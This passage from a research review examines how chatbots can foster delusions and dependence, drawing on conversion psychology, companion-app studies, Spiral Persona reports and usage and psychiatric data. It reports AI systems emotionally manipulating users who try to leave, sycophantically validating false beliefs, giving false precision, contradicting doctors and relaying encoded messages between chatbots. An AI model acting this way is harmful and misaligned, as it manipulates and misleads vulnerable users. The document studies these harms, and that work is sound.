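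To test the loop, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play an employee with some degree of paranoia who was worried about an incident at work, while another copy played the chatbot. In 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. No human took part, and the researchers had told the chatbot what attitude to adopt, from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it. The simulation shows that the loop can occur between two copies of a language model, but it is weak evidence about people. The researchers call much of their proposal speculative.

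The comparison with a human pair is also limited, because a person who shares a delusion believes it and will presumably defend it, whereas chatbots tend to change their position too readily when users challenge them. When Brooks confronted Lawrence with Gemini's verdict, Lawrence agreed that "a lot of what we built was simulated". A user can therefore end the agreement by pushing back firmly, but she needs a reason to do so, and that reason will often have to come from another source.

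Pollak (2026), a psychiatrist who works on AI-associated delusions, describes the user's situation as "a bubble of two". Members of an ordinary echo chamber at least share standards for judging facts. In a bubble of two, the user's bond with the chatbot is stronger than their bonds with other people, and it blocks outside information. This is a practical problem for psychiatry, which defines a delusion partly by its conflict with the beliefs of the person's community. If every user has a private standard, it is unclear which community a clinician should consult.

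Pollak does not expect society to break up completely into such pairs. These pairs also seem more fragile than groups in one respect. When a member of a high-demand group has doubts, other members can visit, argue and reassure. In a bubble of two, the user is the only believer, so the belief ends if she gives it up.

In the essay, Pollak is more sympathetic than most writers on the subject to what users get from these conversations. Pollak thinks many are rediscovering the pleasure of pursuing an idea, sometimes after years in which work or family left no time for it. Because the feeling is unfamiliar, some mistake it for a revelation. They also overestimate how much they are steering the conversation. This would help to explain why privileged knowledge is so persuasive, since a user who thinks she worked out a theory herself will not suspect that she has taken a chatbot's word for it.

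### Displacing people without forbidding them

A high-demand group that wants to separate members from their families has to take steps that relatives may notice and object to, such as asking members to move in or having someone listen to their calls. Chatbots rarely demand anything like this. They displace other people mainly by being easier to talk to, since they answer at three in the morning and don't get bored with a subject.

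Suppose the woman with the web shop starts telling the assistant about her marriage because her sister is asleep. The next time, she does it because she has already given the assistant the background. Each choice is reasonable, but after some months her sister has missed most of the story and can give only vague advice. The assistant now has more of the story than her sister does, which makes it more sensible to consult the assistant and less likely that anyone will notice its mistakes. The woman might truthfully say that she and her sister are as close as ever, but Lofland and Stark counted outside ties as weak even when the people close to a convert didn't know what was happening.

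The evidence that assistants displace other sources is suggestive at best. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that people became more inclined to seek advice from a sycophantic assistant, relative to friends and family, but people can consult an assistant more without losing friends. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness, social isolation and emotional dependence. The most isolated participants accounted for these links, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

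Some companion apps, which offer friendship or romance and often earn more when people stay longer, do try to stop users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six of them for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had GPT-4o play a user for four exchanges, said goodbye and recorded the reply, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss:

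| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Real users would see these replies less often than the table suggests, because most don't say goodbye. In three sets of real conversations with Flourish and other chatbots, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent of conversations contained a farewell.

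To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. When it replied "I exist solely for you, remember?", they sent 0.93 messages. Curiosity explained why people stayed when the companion hinted at something more to say, and anger made people write more after every kind of manipulative reply. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

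These tactics delay people by a minute or two, which is far from isolating them from their friends. Needy or coercive replies also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app. Over several months, a companion that is pleasant and always available probably displaces more human contact than one that pressures people to stay. De Freitas and colleagues did not test whether general assistants such as ChatGPT use similar tactics.

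### People with nobody else to ask

A chatbot can't displace friends a user doesn't have, and someone who is housebound or newly bereaved may realistically have no one else to talk to. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) cite research suggesting that AI companions can provide cheap, accessible emotional support and ease loneliness, although they also see profound risks. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which companions reduced loneliness by making people feel heard. According to Dohnány and colleagues, some users have reported feeling happier or having fewer suicidal thoughts.

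This is a good reason not to treat every attachment to a chatbot as a harm. The problem of authority remains, though, because a chatbot that comforts someone well may still be wrong about her theory or her illness. An isolated user is also the least likely to have someone who will notice the mistake.

Dohnány and colleagues discuss a study of general knowledge questions in which people's beliefs shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less. If that also holds for personal questions, a lonely person could grow fond of a chatbot without giving its opinions much extra weight. But general knowledge is a poor test of this, since few people care deeply about their answers to such questions.

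Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim sentience or express romantic or even platonic interest in users. The case against platonic interest is weak, because their automated coder identified it poorly (people confirmed only one of the six messages it flagged) and a ban might take away something lonely users value. The case against claiming sentience is stronger, because the claim may mislead people and there is little evidence that they need it to feel heard. A companion can also offer support without pressing users to stay. Flourish, a companion designed for wellbeing, let the simulated user leave without manipulation all 200 times.

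## How small steps lead to large commitments

A user who is free to stop using a chatbot may continue because of what she has already done on its advice. Suppose the woman with the web shop had taken two months to leave her husband. First the assistant drafts a distant text message to him, and she sends it. Then it suggests that she keep a diary of his unkind remarks, tell her sister how unhappy she is, and view a flat or two. By the time it recommends signing a lease, doing so is a small step beyond what she has already done.

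Psychologists have several explanations for why each step makes the next one easier. On the self-perception account, people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour, so keeping the diary leads her to see herself as someone who is preparing to leave. She may also stick to what she has told her sister because she wants to be consistent. She may carry on to avoid feeling that she has wasted time or effort she can't get back (sunk costs). And if a step was painful, she may decide that it must have been worth the pain (effort justification).

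All of these can raise the assistant's authority as well as her commitment. If its advice about the lease is bad, its advice about the text message may have been bad too, and she has already acted on that.

### Agreeing to something small

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments in 1966 as *Compliance Without Pressure*. In the first, a man from a consumer group telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them a few questions about household soap. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes, counting and classifying the products they owned. Of the women he had asked about soap, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of those he had never called. Among women whose first call only described the group, 28 percent agreed, so familiarity with the caller explains little of the difference.

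In the second experiment, residents received one of four small requests. Two weeks later, a different person with no apparent link to the first requester asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front yard.

| First request | Agreed to the huge sign |
|---|---|
| Display a small safe-driving sign | 76% |
| Sign a safe-driving petition | 48% |
| Display a small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 48% |
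| Sign a petition to keep California beautiful | 47% |
| None | 17% |

The second visitor was a stranger, so the residents can't have agreed because they liked the first one. The groups were small, though, with 19 of 25 people agreeing in the top row and 4 of 24 in the bottom row.

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out that Freedman and Fraser never reported how many residents agreed to the small request. Their percentages include everyone they approached, even those who refused it. The experiment is therefore a less tidy illustration than textbooks suggest, but the comparison is fair, because leaving out the people who refused would have meant comparing unusually obliging people with ordinary ones.

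Later research found a much weaker effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, which pooled earlier experiments, found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions, roughly the difference between 58 and 42 percent of people agreeing. The technique worked only when the request served a good cause. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. People had become less willing to comply in general, which is unsurprising because the request was to let a group of unfamiliar men go through their cupboards.

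Some good evidence supports the self-perception explanation. If helping leads people to conclude that they are helpful, then paying them should spoil the effect, since they can attribute their behaviour to the money. *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect* (Burger and Caldwell, 2003) found this pattern. People who received a dollar for signing a petition about homelessness were less likely than unpaid signers to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later they were less willing to work on a food drive.

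But a 1995 study by Donald Gorassini and James Olson doesn't fit. They measured self-image and compliance in the same people. Doing a small favour raised both on average, but the people who came to see themselves as more altruistic were not the ones who later agreed to more. In a 1999 review of the research, *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger concludes that several processes operate together, including self-perception, consistency and commitment.

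A compliment can apparently replace the small request. According to Macmillan's *The effect of self-perception processes on compliance*, people in the 2003 study were also more likely to give their time later if the researchers had praised them as thoughtful and caring. An assistant that tells a user she is brave for facing the truth about her marriage may therefore make a later commitment easier, even if she hasn't made a small one first. Nobody seems to have tested this with a chatbot.

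### Paying a high price to get in

Effort justification starts from the observation that people often value a group more when joining it was unpleasant. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills randomly assigned 63 college women to different initiations, which ruled out the explanation that only people already keen on a group put up with a harsh one.

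The women had volunteered for group discussions on the psychology of sex. To get in, a third of them had to read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the male experimenter. Another third read milder words aloud, such as "petting", and the rest read nothing. Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was her new group. She was actually hearing a recording that the researchers had made as dull as they could, in which three students discussed the sexual behaviour of animals.

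The women rated the discussion and its members on 17 scales from 0 to 15. Their total ratings averaged 195 after the severe initiation, 171 after the mild one and 167 after none. Aronson and Mills attributed the result to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that clash. A woman who has just embarrassed herself to join a group doesn't want to think the group is worthless, so she finds something to like in it.

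The mild initiation made no appreciable difference. Aronson and Mills suggest that it required too little of the women to need justifying. Most of what an assistant suggests requires even less of a user, so effort justification can't explain how her commitment begins. It might help explain why she continues after losing sleep, money or friends over it.

It is doubtful how far the finding extends to real groups. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the experiment with 70 people and found that the effect of a severe initiation depended on whether they were rewarded for completing it. *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* followed six sets of recruits through an American fraternity's months-long induction and found little evidence that harsher treatment bound them to the group. Cimino and Thomas (2026), in *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?*,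 describe the rigorous, direct evidence for the supposed benefits of hazing as "minimal".

### Interpretive drift among English magicians

These experiments lasted hours or weeks, and in each someone made a request. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann described a slower process, in which people changed mostly because of what they practised. For *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989), she spent more than a year in the early 1980s among magicians in and around London. She joined covens and ritual groups, went through initiations and did the novices' exercises. Most of the magicians were educated, middle-class people with ordinary jobs, and a number worked with computers.

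They typically took up magic out of curiosity, by reading a book or trying a course, and found that they enjoyed it. Few had weighed the evidence first. Belief came later, if at all. Luhrmann called this interpretive drift, a slow, often unnoticed shift in how people make sense of events as they get involved in an activity.

Part of the drift is a change in what people notice. A novice who learns astrology or the tarot acquires new categories, and they lead her to notice many coincidences she would once have overlooked. Suppose her group holds a ritual to bring her new opportunities. That goal is so vague that a phone call from an old colleague can count as a success. If nothing happens, she can say that the group performed the ritual badly or that the result will take another form. She needn't ask whether magic works, because she is thinking about how well this ritual went.

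Experience changes as well. As novices practised meditation and visualization, their mental images became more vivid and their rituals more moving. This happened to Luhrmann too. She has described waking to see six druids standing at her window one morning, after months of this practice and an evening reading a novel about Arthurian Britain. An experience like that gives people something to describe in the vocabulary of magic, though it doesn't prove that druids exist.

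On Luhrmann's account, magicians argued for magic to explain an involvement they already had. When sceptics pressed them, they defended their practice in several incompatible ways. Some said that magic was real and that scientists had not yet recognised it. Others said that it belonged to a separate plane where ordinary standards of proof don't apply, that all truth is relative, or that magic was a valuable myth and not literally true. The same person might use different defences on different days.

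Luhrmann went through the same training and had some of the same experiences without becoming a believer. She attributed this partly to her career, since an anthropologist who said that rituals affected the physical world would have lost her credibility. This is only one case, but it suggests that practice can change what people experience without determining what they believe, and that someone with a strong outside reason to stay sceptical can stop short of belief.

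Most of the magicians had sought magic out, so Luhrmann's account may exaggerate the effect of practice. In *Becoming Believers*, Smith and Stewart (2011) report on the 18 months one researcher spent in a new spiritualist group with five other recruits. They conclude that most of conversion happens before a person meets anyone who is trying to convert them. One recruit had no active religion but arrived convinced that "there must be something else".

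Their study also includes an example of how a group can interpret an experience for its members. One evening the researcher appeared to channel a spirit, then told the others that no spirit had been involved. The leader insisted that one had, and praised the researcher's remarkable talent as a medium. After the session, another member admitted that she had made up her own spirit too, and asked whether any of it was real.

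### What happens when a prediction fails

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the best-known study of a clearly failed prediction, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter concluded that such a failure can strengthen people's gradual commitment instead of freeing them from it. They described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman from the Chicago area who said she had learned from beings in space that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful.

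Observers joined the group by pretending to believe. According to the book, some members had left jobs or given away possessions by the time the saucers failed to arrive. Martin then reported a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided publicity began to seek it. Festinger and his colleagues argued that these people had given up too much to admit a mistake, and that each new convert would make their belief easier to keep. The book became a standard illustration of cognitive dissonance.

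In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged almost all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using long-sealed papers from Festinger's archive. Kelly argues that the group was already recruiting energetically before the date, and that afterwards Martin recanted, the members soon gave up the belief, and the recruiting stopped. The researchers also interfered with the group they were studying. They made up psychic messages, and Riecken, whom members took for a spiritual authority, later said he had helped precipitate the events at the book's climax. Kelly accuses the researchers of knowing that their central claims were false.

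Martin kept some of her beliefs and went on channelling messages for decades as Sister Thedra. But keeping a general belief in space beings is much less surprising than preaching a failed prophecy with new energy. Even by the book's account, this was one group, and the observers made up a good part of it. The case is no longer reliable evidence that people cling harder to a belief once events have refuted it.

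### Spiral Personas

Something like the magicians' drift appeared among chatbot users in 2025. Adele Lopez described it that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, after reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of user accounts, mostly on Reddit. Many of these users said that a self-aware being had emerged in their chatbot, which was nearly always ChatGPT running GPT-4o. These personas, or characters played by the model, wrote about the same few subjects, including recursion, consciousness and above all spirals, so Lopez called them Spiral Personas.

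Lopez sets out a typical course:

1. **Awakening (April 2025).** The user reports that an entity has emerged. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun with a "seed", a prompt from the internet that was supposed to bring one out.
2. **Paired identity (May).** The user introduces the persona on Reddit, with a few lines of their own above its long manifesto. They call themselves a "dyad" and sign their posts jointly. The relationship often becomes romantic, and the user's earlier interests fade from the account.
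3. **Project (June).** The pair write new seeds, save text from which other models can recreate the persona, start a forum or website, or campaign for the rights of AI systems.
4. **Public advocacy (June and July).** The persona now writes nearly everything that appears under the user's name. Some users carry messages back and forth between two chatbots, and in one case the messages were in an encoding that the users probably couldn't read.

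The sequence looks like gradual commitment because each stage requires more than the one before, and few people would agree on the first day to spend their evenings copying messages between machines. However, Lopez warns that the timing varied a great deal, that the stages did not always come in this order, and that the last one is placed at the end partly for the sake of the story.

The method also limits the findings. One person read public posts by hand and judged what they had in common. Everyone Lopez could find had already gone public, so the study can't show how often an "awakening" leads to advocacy. It would have missed people who enjoyed a strange conversation in April and then forgot about it.

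Lopez's title is also more alarming than some of the observations. Lopez describes psychosis as the exception and many cases as rather benign, and says the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. Lopez still considers most of the personas harmful, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs, but gives no count to support this. The people most often affected seemed to be those who used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness, brain injury or neurodivergent condition, or were interested in mysticism.

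A commenter on the post objected that the users might be making an ordinary moral mistake. Someone who believes a sentient being is in trouble, and that posting odd texts on Reddit will help it, has a good reason to post them. The commenter said Lopez's approach was like describing Christianity as an infectious style of writing without mentioning that Christians believe it is true. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity were a large part of the motive, but thought many users were also acting on an inflated sense of importance, which the chatbot had encouraged.

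The objection is good and fits the research on small requests, which found that the technique needs a good cause. But the objection doesn't explain why the users believed the being was sentient. If their main evidence was that the chatbot told them so, their kindness rested on unearned authority. Helping may then have strengthened the belief, since a person who has spent a month campaigning for a being's rights will find it hard to conclude that it was never sentient.

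### Small steps in advice about religion

Ordinary assistants also propose small steps. For *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), Israelsen, Carty and colleagues told 20 models that the user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. They tested every ordered pair of 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism. No model openly campaigned for a change of religion, but all favoured some changes over others. On average, they were most willing to support joining the Catholic Church, and they discouraged becoming a Jehovah's Witness.

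The researchers then examined 28 replies for the influence techniques that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described. They found "Commitment and Consistency" in 23. The consistency part was usually a claim that the new faith continued what the user already valued. The commitment part was mostly encouragement to take a small step, such as reading scripture, attending a service or talking to a religious leader. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that such steps may gradually deepen a person's investment in the change.

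The figure of 23 doesn't show how often models propose small steps, because it combines the two techniques and a single researcher did the coding. The sample also had equal numbers of replies at every level from strong discouragement to strong encouragement, so it doesn't represent ordinary replies. Each conversation was one question and one answer, with no real user, so the researchers couldn't follow how a user behaved.

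A more basic difficulty is that a sensible friend would give the same advice. Someone thinking of becoming a Sikh ought to visit a gurdwara first. The visit may commit her a little, but she may also find it dull, or meet a member who tells her how demanding the life is. A small step can be a test as well as a commitment if it could go badly and she would take a bad result seriously. Asking a chatbot persona for another manifesto is hardly a test, because she will almost certainly get one.

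### A change in what seems real

Most research on chatbots and delusion examines users' false beliefs. Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that this focus misses a more fundamental effect on users' sense of what is real. They draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear to people in experience. On this view, a person's sense that the world is solid and shared comes largely from other people, whose perspectives supplement and sometimes correct her own. A chatbot has no view of the world to correct her with, but it can seem to have one. If it keeps affirming how she sees things, her view may come to feel like plain reality.

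Nielsen and Osler call this existential drift, to distinguish it from epistemic drift, a term psychiatrists have used for a gradual loss of confidence in accepted knowledge. They suggest that a user might feel the tension between the world she shares with the chatbot and the one everybody else lives in, or might not feel it because the chatbot's companionship hides the loneliness that would normally make her notice it. They present both possibilities as speculation and do not equate the drift with psychosis, in which a person can no longer see how odd her view looks to others.

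Luhrmann's magicians make the idea more plausible, since they too changed in what they noticed and felt, not only in what they would assert. If Nielsen and Osler are right, refuting one claim will often achieve little, because the user's way of interpreting things will soon lead to another. But they don't say how a researcher could tell existential drift from many changed beliefs, and until somebody does, the theory will be hard to test.

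The user Nielsen and Osler describe has no real community, much like the user in Pollak's "bubble of two". But the dyads Lopez describes founded forums, shared prompts and welcomed newcomers, so some of these users also knew other people who shared their beliefs.

### Who sets the pace

In the foot-in-the-door experiments, the researchers chose every step. In conversations with chatbots, it is much harder to tell whether the user or the chatbot is leading, and Lopez found evidence for both.

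Many users tried to awaken a persona by pasting in "seeds", which are prompts written for that purpose. When Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, about half produced such a persona. The few personas that opposed the spiral ideology seemed to be copying their users' opinions. In the 19 users' logs that Moore and colleagues analyzed, chatbots also became far more likely to express romantic interest after the user had done so.

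On the other side, users with very different interests ended up writing about the same things, and some were upset to discover that strangers had the "insights" they thought were their own. Most had never shown any interest in starting a movement, and it was often the chatbot that suggested setting up the persona on another company's model. The cases also multiplied suddenly around the start of April 2025, just after a late-March update to GPT-4o, and it is hard to see why so many unconnected people would have changed then.

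Lopez considers whether the personas were pursuing goals of their own, but thinks the pattern most likely emerged without a plan. The evidence can be explained without one. A model that tends to produce certain themes, and that offers a next step whenever a user seems keen, would lead many people in the same direction. Shared seeds and forums would account for the rest of the pattern. Each user could truthfully say that she chose every step, although she had not thought of most of them herself.

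An experiment could separate the two influences by giving people the same assistant for several weeks and varying only whether it suggests what to do next. The closest thing so far came about by accident, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Lopez saw the whole phenomenon subside noticeably that month, as users went back to writing their own posts about their old interests. Some had already stopped, most often because the chatbot had produced a falsehood too blatant to ignore. Others grieved for the model as if a friend or lover had died and joined a campaign to bring it back, which OpenAI did within days.

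## How often users hand their judgment to a chatbot, and which users do

Lopez's Reddit accounts and the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analyzed came from people whose conversations had already turned strange. Measuring how often that happens requires a sample of ordinary conversations. Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Claude's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025.

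The researchers couldn't see what happened to the users, so they rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort this person's beliefs by describing the forest as degraded scrubland. It could distort their value judgment by pressing them to put economic needs first when they don't really think those needs should come first. It could distort their action if they care about the forest but, short of time, submit a public comment the assistant wrote that doesn't express their view.

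Only the rating for beliefs depends on whether the assistant said something false or doubtful. The ratings for values and actions rise as users hand over more of their moral judgments and personal decisions, even if the advice is good. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who has the potential to disempower a patient just by being the expert and controlling the prescriptions. The figures for values and actions therefore include all deference, some of which the assistant may have earned.

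The researchers also rated four amplifying factors, which they expected to make distortion more likely. Three are attachment to the assistant, reliance on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or isolation. The fourth is authority projection, or treating the assistant as a superior whose judgment ranks above one's own. A user who treats it as a tool or a peer scores "none." Telling it "you're the expert on this" is mild, regularly saying things like "you know better than me" is moderate, and saying "I submit to your wisdom completely" is severe.

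### How common each kind is

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded about 93 percent of the conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion of beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
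| Distortion of value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distortion of actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. That is good agreement for such subjective categories, but 50 conversations are far too few to rule out a small error rate, which matters for the rarest ratings. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of the sample, or about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to just one in 200 of the conversations it read, nearly half of the 1,140 would be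 mistakes. The first screen also missed cases. In a separate test, it threw out about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

The figures for authority projection look the least reliable because, oddly, severe cases outnumber moderate ones. When the researchers examined the 539 conversations in those two levels, they found that users most often addressed the assistant as an expert or mentor. But in the next largest group, users reversed the roles and had the assistant call them "Master". Other conversations were role-play.

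This scale also depends on what people say about the assistant, and most people who defer to a source never say so. The woman with the web shop wouldn't have called her assistant a master or a guru. She would have been counted, if at all, under value judgments or actions, where even the moderate level is much more common.

The averages also combine subjects with very different rates. About 40 percent of conversations involved software, and well under 1 percent of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion. The figure was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle (nearer 9.5 in a chart in Anthropic's summary) and about 5 percent each for health and for society and culture.

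If the same rates applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. About 48,000, or 0.048 percent, would show signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief and, in some cases, acted on it.

These are numbers of conversations, and nobody knows how many people they represent. If the severe cases were spread randomly across conversations, a user with 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 53 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99924^1000). They almost certainly aren't, so a smaller number of people probably have many such conversations each. Sharma and colleagues looked at each transcript separately, so their data can't show how the severe cases are distributed among users.

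### Validation, false precision and regret

Sharma and colleagues had Claude group and summarize the conversations, so no researcher read a user's messages. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision, which means giving a specific answer to a question that nobody can answer specifically. Outright invention was much rarer. The distortions most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling.

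Most of these conversations escalated: the assistant confirmed a user's suspicion, and the user came back with a larger one. Conversations about values and actions more often stayed at the same level, with users returning for a verdict or a script each time they had to decide something. In one group, the assistant wrote romantic messages, emojis included, for users to send word for word. It also gave them the odds of success and told them to wait three or four hours.

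Anthropic stresses in its summary that users were not passively manipulated, because they asked for these answers and rarely objected to them. But they may still have trusted the chatbot too much.

Some users sent assistant-drafted messages to partners, relatives or people they were dating, and later came back with regrets such as "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs that users had acted against their own values in this way appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations. Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them, even after losing money or ending relationships. The difference makes sense, because someone who sends a bad message may get an angry reply within minutes, while someone who wrongly believes that his neighbours are spying on him may never get a clear answer.

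The researchers found no case of a user recognizing a distorted value judgment. They could count a case only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so the true figures for all three kinds are probably higher than reported.

### One company, one week

The sample covers one week of conversations on one company's consumer product, and about 60 percent of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since followed with newer models. Other assistants behave differently and attract different users. Examining transcripts one at a time also misses slow changes. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes clinicians seeing a minority of users drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, when any single conversation might look harmless.

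To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. New models came out around then, but the rise was gradual, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a jump. Users may have become more willing to talk about personal problems. Or they may have stopped sending in complaints about plain mistakes as models made fewer of them, leaving a larger share of personal conversations in the sample. A shift toward riskier subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

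It also matters that Anthropic studied itself. The company has acknowledged that analyses published by AI companies "often answer the lab's questions" rather than those of outside researchers. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude conversations.

### What psychiatric records show

Medical records come from outside the AI companies and concern identifiable patients, but they capture only the worst outcomes. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 (0.013 percent) whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that a Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric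 patients and found 38 whom chatbots seemed to have harmed. Eleven of those cases, about 0.02 percent of all the patients searched, mainly involved delusions.

Both counts are surely too low, because they include only patients whose clinicians learned about the chatbot use and wrote it down. In Denmark, only 181 of more than 10 million notes mentioned a chatbot. But *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which about 25 to 50 percent of people said they used chatbots for their mental health. Some of those surveys covered the general population in Germany and Britain, and others covered only Americans who already used chatbots. The Danish notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

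Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013 percent isn't comparable to OpenAI's finding that 0.07 percent of its active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, though they say the two agree. Bergson and colleagues counted patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made them worse, while OpenAI counted people who showed symptoms from any cause. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are psychotic or manic for unrelated reasons.

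The chatbot had apparently amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, and seemed to have set off psychosis in a previously healthy person in only three. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a Danish case of the rarer kind. A man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then for advice on self-development, and later to discuss deeply personal matters. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently confirmed these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians. Seven months after leaving hospital, he was free of symptoms and had a full-time job.

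Østergaard thinks the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But a first manic episode often comes in early adulthood with or without a chatbot, and typing to one for hours may be an early symptom of mania. The cause is easier to identify in a British case. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) attribute the man's mania to drugs. The chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted his doctors' advice.

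### Vulnerable users and likely converts

Sharma and colleagues' category of vulnerability largely overlaps with tension, a turning point and weak outside ties, three of Lofland and Stark's conditions for conversion. The more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the conversation had potential for distortion. Snow and Phillips criticized the older research because people who never convert have problems too. This criticism applies less to the Claude study, which includes distressed users whose conversations went well.

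Even so, some of the association between vulnerability and distortion comes from the subject of conversation. People rarely mention a bereavement while asking for help with code, and conversations about code hardly ever distort anyone's beliefs. The same model also rated both from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation may have scored high on both.

The Vanderbilt records suggest a different predisposition. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 psychotic patients who had used a chatbot for ordinary things like finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues infer that people are especially susceptible early in the illness. Someone having strange experiences for the first time has no diagnosis to explain them and may well ask a chatbot what they mean. But clinicians probably also ask new patients more questions about recent events,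 and so would be more likely to hear about a chatbot.

Isolation seems to matter less than one might expect. About a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude came from users whose support from other people had collapsed. Most users had some support and asked Claude to fill the gaps. In this respect they resemble the members of Nichiren Shoshu, who kept their friends, more than Moon's early followers.

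The affective bond, one of the two conditions best supported by the conversion research, seems to matter here too. Attachment and authority projection were the factors most strongly associated with signs that a distortion had taken hold. It isn't clear whether the attachment or the distortion came first, since a user who has already accepted the assistant's account of her life has a reason to feel close to it.

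### Trials that last for weeks

According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes reported afterwards that they had followed its advice about their health, careers and relationships. So people can act on an assistant's advice without months of attachment. Sharma and colleagues add that the advice brought no discernible lasting benefit to well-being. They also report no such benefit from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a trial with 20 daily sessions in which researchers adjusted how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user.

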